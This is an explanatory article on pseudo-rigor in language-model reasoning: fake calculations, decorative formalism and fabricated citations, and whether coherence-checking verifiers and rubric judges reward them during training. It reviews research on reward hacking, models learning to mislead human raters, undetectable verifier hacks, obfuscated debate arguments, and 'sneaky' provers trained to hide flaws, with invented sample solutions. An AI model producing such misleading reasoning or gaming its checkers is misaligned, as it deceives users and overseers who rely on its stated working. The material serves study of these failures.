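# Pseudo-rigor in AI reasoning: fake calculations, spurious formalism and the checkers that may reward them

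## What pseudo-rigor is and how model reasoning gets checked

Pseudo-rigor is reasoning in which some of the outward marks of careful inference, such as equations, citations and case splits, don't support the conclusion. People and machines both produce it. It matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they now usually write out their working at length (a "chain of thought") before they answer. People read that working to decide whether to trust the answer. Increasingly, other programs also score it, and those scores steer the next round of training. Working that looks sound but isn't can mislead people and score well, and training might then make the problem worse.

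"Pseudo-rigor" describes a property of text and implies nothing about motive or cause. Researchers mostly study parts of it under other names. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses "U-Sophistry" for a model getting better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, though its developers never intended this. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses "solution hacking" for reaching a right answer by a shortcut that does not establish it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "performative" when the model has settled on its answer but goes on writing as if it were still working it out. These concepts overlap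 but are not identical, and performative reasoning, for example, may be valid as an argument.

### An estimate taken apart

In an invented example, a town council asks a model how many public chargers for electric cars the town will need in five years. The model answers 120 and gives this explanation. The town has 6,000 cars, and a fifth of them, or 1,200, will be electric by then. Towns need one charger for every ten electric cars, according to "Harlow and Pike (2021)". The number of chargers is therefore N = (1,200 ÷ 10) × e^(−kt), where k is the rate at which drivers switch to charging at home. Because k is small, N = 120. The explanation ends with two cases, and 120 chargers are enough in both, because the market will adapt if uptake is fast and demand will be lower if it is slow.

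The test for each part is to remove it, or change it, and ask whether the conclusion now has less support than before.

Removing the exponential from the formula doesn't change the answer. The model introduced k, gave it no value and then disregarded it, so 120 comes from dividing 1,200 by 10. The division does affect the answer, since replacing 10 with 20 gives 60. Asking whether the equation as a whole affects the answer is therefore too coarse a test, because some parts of a formula can matter while others don't.

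The citation is harder to judge. The whole estimate depends on the one-to-ten ratio, which badly needs a source. If Harlow and Pike measured that ratio, removing the reference takes away real support. If their paper is about charging times for buses, or does not exist, the council could replace it with any other reference without weakening the estimate. The answer reads the same in either case, so a checker that sees only the answer cannot tell whether the citation supports the ratio.

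Neither branch of the case split uses its own assumption to calculate anything; the model just wrote 120 in both. A working split would calculate a separate figure for each case. If fast uptake means 30% of cars, the town needs 180 chargers, and if slow uptake means 10%, it needs 60. The council would then learn that 120 is the middle of a wide range.

Pseudo-rigor differs from an honest error and can occur without any mistake in the reasoning. An honest error is in a step that the answer depends on. If the model had multiplied wrongly and got 1,500 electric cars, it would have answered 150, and correcting the multiplication would change the answer.

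Not every removable step is suspect. Suppose the model had multiplied 120 by 10 to confirm that it got back to 1,200. The estimate stands without that line, so a crude removal test would classify it with the exponential. But the multiplication would have exposed an error in the division, whereas no fact about the town could have changed the result of the two-case argument. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept a numerical check on a result already derived, but not the same technique used to test a guessed answer against conditions that other answers would also meet.

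### Support and cause

So far "does no work" has meant that a step adds no logical support. It can also mean that the step had no effect on the model's answer, so the model would have said 120 whatever it had written in between. Researchers discuss this causal question as faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning matches what produced the answer. A step can add logical support without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without adding logical support, and experiments exist for both cases.

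Text with no logical content can improve a model's accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models short problems with filler, such as dots or counting numbers, between the question and the space for the answer. On small systems of equations, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an openly available model, rose from 31% to 61%. The model was computing while it processed the filler. When the researchers copied its internal state at the dots from one problem into a matched problem, the answer changed about 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the first problem's answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports gains from irrelevant filler, though smaller than those from ordinary written reasoning, and on multiplication some fillers (lists of animals or fruits) reduced accuracy to near zero.

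In the opposite case, the model ignores a sound step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered numbers in the earlier part of a model's working, left a later, correct self-check in place, and asked for the answer. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered, and sometimes it ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. To measure a step's influence, they slightly change its numbers and record how much the model's confidence in its original answer moves. They do this once with the preceding steps intact and once with those altered too, then average the sizes of the two changes. Both measurements are needed because a step can look dispensable just because its neighbours contain the same information. On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30% of the steps written by the model Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less on a scale that runs to 1.

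*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a blunter method, deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and recording whether the answer changes. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74–88% of steps were necessary by this measure on five of six tasks. The test on the charger estimate is similar, but it relies on a reader to judge whether the argument got weaker, while this method checks only whether the answer changed. A model that remembers the answer can still give it after a vital premise is deleted. Pseudo-rigor, as defined above, concerns whether the reasoning supports the answer, so evidence about what caused the answer bears on it only indirectly.

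### Human precedents

People wrote this way long before language models did. Mathematicians jokingly call it "proof by intimidation" when someone gets an audience to accept a claim by calling it trivial or burying it in jargon. Gian-Carlo Rota credited the phrase to Mark Kac, who had William Feller's lectures in mind. The claim may well be true. In 1930, for example, Ronald Fisher called an integral formula for reproductive value "easily seen", and later researchers had to supply the proofs.

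The economist Paul Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, uses "mathiness" for work that mixes words and symbols as real theory does but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them. One of his targets was a growth model with a new input to production called "location". This input has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe, and the model's creators assert without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer does not count plain errors as mathiness. He describes a proof by Robert Lucas that needed a certain fraction to be below 1, although an expression on the same page made it greater than 1. He calls this an oversight anyone who does math could make, but it bothered him that no colleague, reviewer or editor had caught it before publication.

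He adapts his larger argument from the economics of used cars. Readers who cannot easily tell mathiness from theory start to discount both. Authors then stop doing the hard work of theory because readers no longer reward it, and only mathiness survives. The same argument applies, with little change, to automated readers that do not check.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research seem better. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and showed each of them two real abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about criminal records and job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which made no sense in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of the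 research from 0 to 100, and the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The difference was 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields such as education, and −1.3, statistically no effect, among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

Eriksson acknowledges that the study did not test the most obvious explanation, that people who can check the mathematics do not fall for it. The groups may differ in other ways. The effect was also modest compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Experience in reading research gave no protection, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

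Language models now do much of this sort of judging, and in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on them. They gave model judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and altered the wrong one to look more convincing. When it had fabricated citations and scholarly jargon, Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to chance. Typeset equations and step headers misled the judges much less, and all three stayed above 91%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the formatting test used school mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer, and the citation test used general-knowledge questions, where it often cannot. But warning Gemma about false shows of authority raised its score to 74.8%, so the fake scholarship must have caused a good share of its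 errors.

### How training uses a checker

A language model first learns to imitate a vast body of mostly human text by predicting it. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a problem several times, a verifier (any program, model or person that scores output) gives each attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how one popular method, GRPO, adjusts each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the two get about +1.73 and the six about −0.58. The calculation does not depend on why an attempt scored 1, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives (wrong or unsupported work that passes).

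An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, which a simple program can often compare with an answer key. A process reward depends on the reasoning steps, so something has to read them. Here, that reader is a coherence-checking verifier, which judges whether the reasoning is internally consistent without access to the true answer.

Rule-based programs and language models make different errors as checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker had a false-positive rate of zero but rejected 10.4% of correct answers. Such checkers often reject correct answers because of notation. A language model used as a verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6%. The rule-based checker's rate of zero applies only to final answers, since it compares those with an answer key and doesn't check the steps. If the reasoning must also be valid,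 every correct answer it accepts despite bad steps is a false positive.

When no answer key exists, developers train a second model to score outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the first model's outputs, the second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish three things: what developers want, such as correctness; what human raters approve in the few minutes they have; and what the second model scores highly. Training directly optimizes only the third. If raters are lenient toward assertive or long-winded answers, the second model probably will be too. Its score is therefore a proxy reward, and reward hacking means raising that score without improving, or while harming, what it stands for.

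Rubrics are meant to make the proxy more accurate. The judge scores the answer on a list of weighted criteria instead of forming one overall impression, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A rubric for the charger question might give 6 points for the car count and a final figure, 2 for a source for the ratio and 2 for considering more than one scenario. If the judge checks only whether each item is present, the padded answer above gets all 10 points, while a bare estimate that admits it has no source for the ratio gets 6.

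Something like this happens in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions. They looked at the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met, and measured how many a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a sixth of the wrongly credited cases, the answer made the main claim but omitted the required rationale, contrast or qualifier.

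### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that training against verifiers that check coherence produces pseudo-rigor. Steps that look like inference earn credit whether or not they support anything, and they are often easier to produce than steps that do, so training selects for them. If this is right, pseudo-rigor should increase during such training, increase more when the verifier is weak, and take forms that the particular verifier does not detect.

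Imitation of human text could produce the same symptoms without a verifier. Eriksson complains that social scientists include mathematics to make their papers look more impressive. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) found in studies with 3,193 participants that people are tempted to calculate simply because numbers are present, even when the right answer needs no calculation. A model that learned from such writers would pad its arguments even before reinforcement learning.

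Alternatively, the model may reach the limit of its ability and keep writing what looks like a solution, much as a student who is stuck in an exam still fills the page. If so, pseudo-rigor should increase with difficulty, and Ren and colleagues do find more solution hacking on harder problems and in weaker models.

The remaining alternative explanation is that models are rewarded only for final answers. Any route to the right answer earns the reward, so training does not discourage bad reasoning. These explanations can all be partly true at once. Models could learn the habits by imitation, use them when problems are difficult, and keep the ones that lead to reward. But the outcome-reward explanation and the main hypothesis imply opposite remedies. Mang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards reinforce miracle steps, and they propose a grader that reads the reasoning. Under the main hypothesis,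 such a grader is the source of the problem unless it can distinguish real support from apparent support.

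## Why a checker could select for appearance: the theoretical case

Few people dispute that coherence-checking verifiers accept some wrong work, or that training makes accepted work more common. The case against such verifiers starts from these two facts, but the wrong work they accept often doesn't spread, because sound work spreads too and can crowd it out.

### Three rounds of grading

In an example with illustrative numbers, a grader accepts sound work with probability 0.9, polished wrong work with probability 0.3, and plain wrong work with probability 0.05. Polished wrong work has definitions, equations and a confident last line, but doesn't establish its answer. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of work by its acceptance probability, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

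| Share of the model's output (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem the model sometimes solves** | | | | |
| Sound | 20 | 73 | 94 | 98 |
| Polished wrong | 10 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain wrong | 70 | 14 | 1 | <1 |
| **Problem the model cannot solve** | | | | |
| Polished wrong | 10 | 40 | 80 | 96 |
| Plain wrong | 90 | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| **Sound work is terse, and the grader accepts only 20% of it** | | | | |
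| Sound | 20 | 38 | 43 | 36 |
| Polished wrong | 10 | 29 | 48 | 62 |
| Plain wrong | 70 | 33 | 9 | 2 |

On the problem that the model sometimes solves, the grader's mistakes hardly matter. Polished wrong answers become slightly more common in the first round and then decline, but their share of all wrong answers rises from an eighth at the start to 97% after three rounds. Training mostly produces correct solutions, yet someone who read only the wrong answers might conclude that it was producing convincing nonsense.

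On the problem that the model cannot solve, there is no sound work to crowd out polished wrong work, so the polished wrong work comes to dominate. The grader's acceptance rate rises from 7.5% to 29%, so a chart of the reward would look like learning. The pressure towards pseudo-rigor should therefore be concentrated on problems beyond the model's ability. The arithmetic treats each problem separately, but one network answers all of them, so habits rewarded on hard problems could carry over to easier ones.

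In the last case, the grader favors long solutions and accepts terse sound work less often than polished wrong work. The share of sound work still rises for two rounds, because most of its competition is plain wrong work, which is accepted even less often. A developer who stopped the experiment then would have reported a success, but by round ten the share has fallen to about 3%.

Selection can also add padding to correct work. Suppose the grader passes a sound solution 95% of the time with three redundant lemmas and 90% of the time without them. The ratio of padded to unpadded solutions would then grow by about 5.6% each round. If the two versions were equally common at the start, the padded one would be nearly nine times as common after 40 rounds. The answers would be no less accurate, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

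### When wrong work wins

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same kind of competition from GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Their equation has the form biologists use for natural selection. If p is the share of wrong work, then

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. J is the acceptance rate for sound work minus the acceptance rate for wrong work. When J is positive, wrong work dies out, and a noisier grader only makes this slower. When J is negative, wrong work takes over. At p = 1 the right-hand side is zero whatever the grader does, so training cannot create a sound solution that the model never produces. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and accuracy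 rose or fell according to the sign of J.

They injected those errors at random, so no style of wrong answer was more likely to be accepted than another. But if a grader favors polished answers, J changes as the model's output changes. In the terse case above, J falls from about +0.12 to about −0.10 as the wrong work becomes more polished and the grader accepts more of it. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for errors that a model can learn to trigger.

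Rad and colleagues also find a winner-take-all effect among correct solutions. When the grader accepts several kinds of solution equally often, GRPO converges on whichever was most common at the start. A padded style that the model picked up from human text could therefore become dominant even if no grader prefers it. This would make it hard to tell whether the style came from imitation or from selection by the grader.

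Results from one study make a negative J plausible. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers on 12 benchmarks without an answer key. Graders recognized correct answers less often on hard problems, and they missed more of the errors that came from stronger models. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi quote from this work, graders rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. The share of wrong answers that a grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. J would be well below zero if both extremes held at once, but they come from different comparisons, so they don't establish that this happens.

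### Selection error and optimism

J applies to yes-or-no verdicts. For graders that give scores, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use two measures in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, and they calculated both for a range of flawed verifiers before training against them. Selection error is the probability that the verifier, given two pieces of work of different true value, scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true value. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

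Suppose three solutions have true values of 0.9 (terse and sound), 0.6 (sound apart from one gap) and 0.1 (polished and wrong).

| Grader | Terse, sound | One gap | Polished, wrong | Signed gap | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Severe | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Same mark for all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.37 | 0.50 |
| Swayed by style | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.17 | 0.67 |

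GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so the lenient and severe graders both push training in the right direction. The grader that gives every answer 0.9 is the most optimistic of the four but provides no training signal. The grader influenced by style is the least optimistic of the three generous graders but does the most damage, because it gets two of the three comparisons wrong.

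For independent yes-or-no verdicts on one sound and one wrong solution, selection error equals (1 − J)/2, so the critical value J = 0 corresponds to a coin flip. Unlike selection error, the sign of the gap distinguishes overrated work from underrated work. This matters because a model can learn to produce more of what the checker overrates, whereas underrated work becomes rarer. But both measures depend on which solutions the tester includes, and training changes the mix of solutions the model produces.

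### What else the argument needs

The wrong answers a verifier accepts must also have something in common for a model to learn to produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that accepted every right answer and also any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off below what training with a clean verifier achieved. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that was never run and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05, but the correct answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

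So a rule that only matched a word rewarded fake calculation. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to how common the associated behaviour was at the start and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. A common behaviour with worse outputs led to collapse, a common one with better outputs led to a plateau, and a rare one with worse outputs faded away. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another test, narrowing the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted made the result worse, because the narrower range was all on one side of the correct answer.

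In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found no such growth with a verifier that people use in practice. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests, which some wrong programs passed, and once with about a hundred stricter tests per task. The leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two trained models finished only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs.

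Zhang interprets this as selection among existing errors, not the learning of a new exploit, and makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The model may not have learned an exploit because each leaky test had a different flaw, so a wrong program that passed on one task didn't help on the next. Pseudo-rigor would be reusable, like the word "python", because the same show of care can impress a grader on any problem.

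The remaining condition is that the grader judges answers by how they look. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) starts by noting that if a judge passes more answers than are correct, the excess must be wrong answers, so it can't exceed 1 minus the model's accuracy. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. When the model's written reasoning was suppressed, accuracy stayed near 20% while the pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, leaving a gap of about 74 points out of a possible 80. When the model could reason first and began at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points. Rewarding answers that matched the answer key produced no inflation, which suggests that the judge caused it.

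These accepted errors were shorter, on average, than the ones the judge had accepted before training, and they weren't padded. A growing share of convincing errors therefore doesn't by itself show a growing share of pseudo-rigor, and someone has to examine what the errors consist of.

Adding judges of the same kind helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three graders each accept 30% of polished wrong work, all three would accept only 2.7% of it if their mistakes were independent, but the full 30% if their mistakes were identical. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, even though all the judges had to accept an answer for it to pass. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's helped far more, cutting its false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer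 only by making the same mistake itself. The protection weakens on problems that neither the model nor the judge can solve, and it covers only the answer, so a correct answer with fake working would still pass.

### What the training record cannot reveal

In the arithmetic so far, wrong work gains on sound work only if the grader scores it higher. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that wrong work can gain even when the verifier accepts every correct response. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) They call an accepted wrong response a hack. Their proof assumes that the verifier never changes and that training smoothly follows the exact gradient of the reward, whereas real training takes small, noisy steps.

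Hacks and correct responses then earn the same reward, and because both depend on the same model parameters, an update that favours one also affects the other. Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share of accepted responses grows exactly when the sum of two terms is positive. The first, hack bias, is never negative and increases with the existing share of hacks. The second, leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. Learning to write fuller derivations might be such a change if it helps a model solve problems but helps it even more to get wrong solutions accepted.

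A growing hacked share doesn't have to mean falling accuracy. With p for the acceptance rate and q for the hacked share, reward rises while correctness falls when

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted work shifts towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more overall. In the simplest example, with one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, the hack gains on the correct response whenever it is already more common. If the starting probabilities are 20% correct, 30% hacked and 50% rejected, the hacked share and correctness both grow. If they are 10%, 80% and 10%, correctness falls from the start. Simulations of a slightly more complex problem behaved similarly. Correctness improved when hacks began at 10% of accepted responses, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

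The paper then shows that a developer cannot, in general, detect hacks from a complete log of the prompts, responses, verdicts and parameters. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are hacks. Training does not depend on whether responses are actually correct, so it runs identically in both worlds and produces the same log. No monitor that uses only the log can tell the worlds apart. Even given that hacks exist, such a monitor cannot guarantee to identify which responses they are, and no adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct responses.

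These are worst-case results. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the imagined worlds. A mathematician reading the log would have much of that knowledge. But more verdicts from the same verifier would not help.

Audits that reveal whether an accepted response is really correct do help. The correction from these audits makes audited hacks less likely without changing how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment, so the probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses. This is guaranteed only if the audits cover every hack the model produces and the correction outweighs the pressure towards hacks.

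Their language-model experiment used much lighter audits. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace digits according to a rule, and the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. They had built the shortcut into the prompts and trained the model on examples of it beforehand, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works in a real network but not how often it arises on its own.

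### Arguments too long to check

Even a careful reader who checks an argument step by step may miss its flaw. This problem arose in research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Researchers hoped that any false argument would contain a bad step that the opponent could point to. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports trials with human debaters and physics questions, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The paper calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

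They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, with a new statement. Each level doubles the number of steps, so after ten levels there are 1,024 at the bottom, exactly one of them false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

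Such an argument would pass most tests for pseudo-rigor. Deleting steps to find ones that don't affect the conclusion would turn up none, because every step matters. Nearly every step is also true, so a grader that scores each step would give the argument over 99%. An honest argument can look the same, since it may also be long and depend on every step. Asking whether the argument reflects how the debater reached the belief doesn't help either, because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, an honest expert who relies on intuition may have to construct a quite different argument for a lay judge.

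Readers of the post suggested remedies. One was to make both sides write out their whole case first, so that each could quote any unsupported line in the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. Another was to debate whether an argument is suspiciously convoluted, but an expert's sense that it is may be an intuition that is hard to defend before a judge.

Later work has not settled the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that length is hard to avoid because a calculation that is short for an AI can become infeasibly long once every step is simple enough for a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the honest side can only guess where the flaw is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way its protocol could fail, but expresses optimism about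 a new design, prover-estimator debate. That design has since been published with formal guarantees, and researchers disagree about how much it changes. Some think the remaining difficulty is mainly that the judge may reject correct arguments (a failure of completeness). Others doubt that the design should change anyone's view of the original problem much.

The people in the trials were trying to win with false claims, but selection doesn't require intent. A model that produces long arguments with an occasional hidden flaw will earn reward for the flawed ones that pass the checker. By the arithmetic above, these will become more common wherever sound arguments are scarce.

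### Predictions

If pseudo-rigor grows during training because the checker selects for it, replacing the checker with an exact reward and changing nothing else should stop the growth. Training with a grader that counts citations should produce more citations, and they should be bad if the grader doesn't check the references. The checker's selection error, measured on the model's current output, should predict the damage better than its average error rate measured before training.

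If a checker selects for appearance, pseudo-rigor should also be most common on problems that the model rarely solves. Limited ability would produce the same pattern without a checker, so a correlation with difficulty can't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing rates of pseudo-rigor on the same hard problems before and after training can distinguish them, as long as a control group of models trains for just as long on a reward that the appearance of the work can't influence.

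Imitation is harder to separate from selection, because a checker can only reinforce pseudo-rigor that the model already produces, and the model learns it from human text. Pseudo-rigor in a model that hasn't yet been trained with a checker therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if training with a weak checker left the frequency of pseudo-rigor unchanged on problems where the model produces little sound work.

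## Training models to convince a judge

Two experiments from 2024 provided the first substantial evidence of how rewarding a model for convincing a judge affects the reasoning it writes out. Researchers at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model would accept. Wen and colleagues trained models against programs used in place of human raters. Both groups then showed the output to people who had little time to judge it, to test whether writing that satisfied a program would also convince a person. Critics have since found serious faults in the second experiment, and later studies have followed up on both.

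### A game between prover and verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any error. Human readers are expensive, so the paper uses a small language model, the verifier, in their place. A larger model, the prover, writes the solutions.

A verifier counts as able to check a prover when two conditions hold. Let π(x) be the solution that prover π writes for problem x, v the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and correct(x, z) 1 if solution z ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise.

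Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every prover π′ of the same class as π, and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

So the prover always gets the right answer and the verifier always accepts it, while no prover of the same class, even one trying to deceive the verifier, can get a wrong answer accepted. Kirchner and colleagues restricted the provers to one class because they wanted to know whether to trust a model of a given size and training, so the verifier only has to withstand models like that one. No neural network meets either condition exactly, so in practice the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers from adversaries with a limited training budget.

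Both conditions depend only on the final answer. A solution with the right answer satisfies completeness equally well with or without steps that contribute nothing to it. The game can therefore discourage pseudo-rigor only indirectly, for instance if wrong solutions contain more of it and the verifier learns to give such solutions lower scores.

The method is named after a game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover then responds as well as it can. Kirchner and colleagues prove that such a game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of any real model, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the stable outcome.

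Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. They then use reinforcement learning to train a new prover, which is prompted to play one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it should explain a correct solution. In the "sneaky" role, it should insert a subtle flaw that changes the answer and keep the rest as coherent as possible. The researchers add its solutions from both roles to the pool used to train the next verifier. Nothing else carries over between rounds, and the prover and verifier never train on the same problems.

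The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the attempts in its batch:

R = c × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 if the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. With four invented solutions, the rewards come out like this:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
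|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, polished | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right, clear | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right, hard to follow | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, clumsy | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover is penalized most for a wrong answer that is convincing. But a correct answer that is hard for the verifier to follow gets no more reward than an unconvincing wrong one, so the reward sacrifices some correct answers for clarity.

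Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, but it worked less well. It gave the verifier's score to answers that suited the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and a fixed penalty to the rest. The helpful and sneaky solutions seem to have drifted into different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of looking for errors. A tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training under this reward, whereas under the first reward it was close to guessing by the last round. A verifier trained on correct labels may therefore still end up judging appearance if appearance predicts the label.

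### What training did to the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to reach correct final answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

Seventy-five contractors judged the model's solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made almost 16,000 judgments on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the model had written them before it was trained to convince a judge. They were slower and less accurate on the solutions it wrote afterwards, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve.

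No verifier read the working in that run, so an outcome reward can make a model's written reasoning worse even without a judge. It is less clear whether the result counts as pseudo-rigor, because solving a problem twice can expose an error, though only to a reader who can follow both attempts. The measurement also has a weakness, because the researchers asked contractors whether the whole solution was valid but labelled solutions by their final answers. A contractor who rejected a correct answer because of a bad step would probably have been marked wrong.

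With the game, the helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent, and contractors judged them faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, contractors judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's. The game made the model more accurate while preserving the legibility it had learned partly from human-written mathematics.

The sneaky prover changed more. At the end of the first round, one of its solutions added 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from the fourth round, which worked out how much each flatmate owed for paint for three rooms, made only one error. It correctly added 600, 300 and 250 square feet to get 1,150, but then divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three and that each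 owed $100 instead of $75.

To check whether this was a trend, the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The worst portion of a sneaky solution continued to score very low, but the average over all portions rose from round to round, as would be expected if the solutions had one localised flaw among valid steps. Not all the published examples fit this pattern. Another solution from late in the fourth round, which the verifier also scored highly, gives November 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get about 16.7.

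The false division in the paint solution looks like an arithmetic slip, although the model was instructed to make an error. Correcting it changes the answer, so the division isn't decorative and the solution contains no pseudo-rigor in the sense used here.

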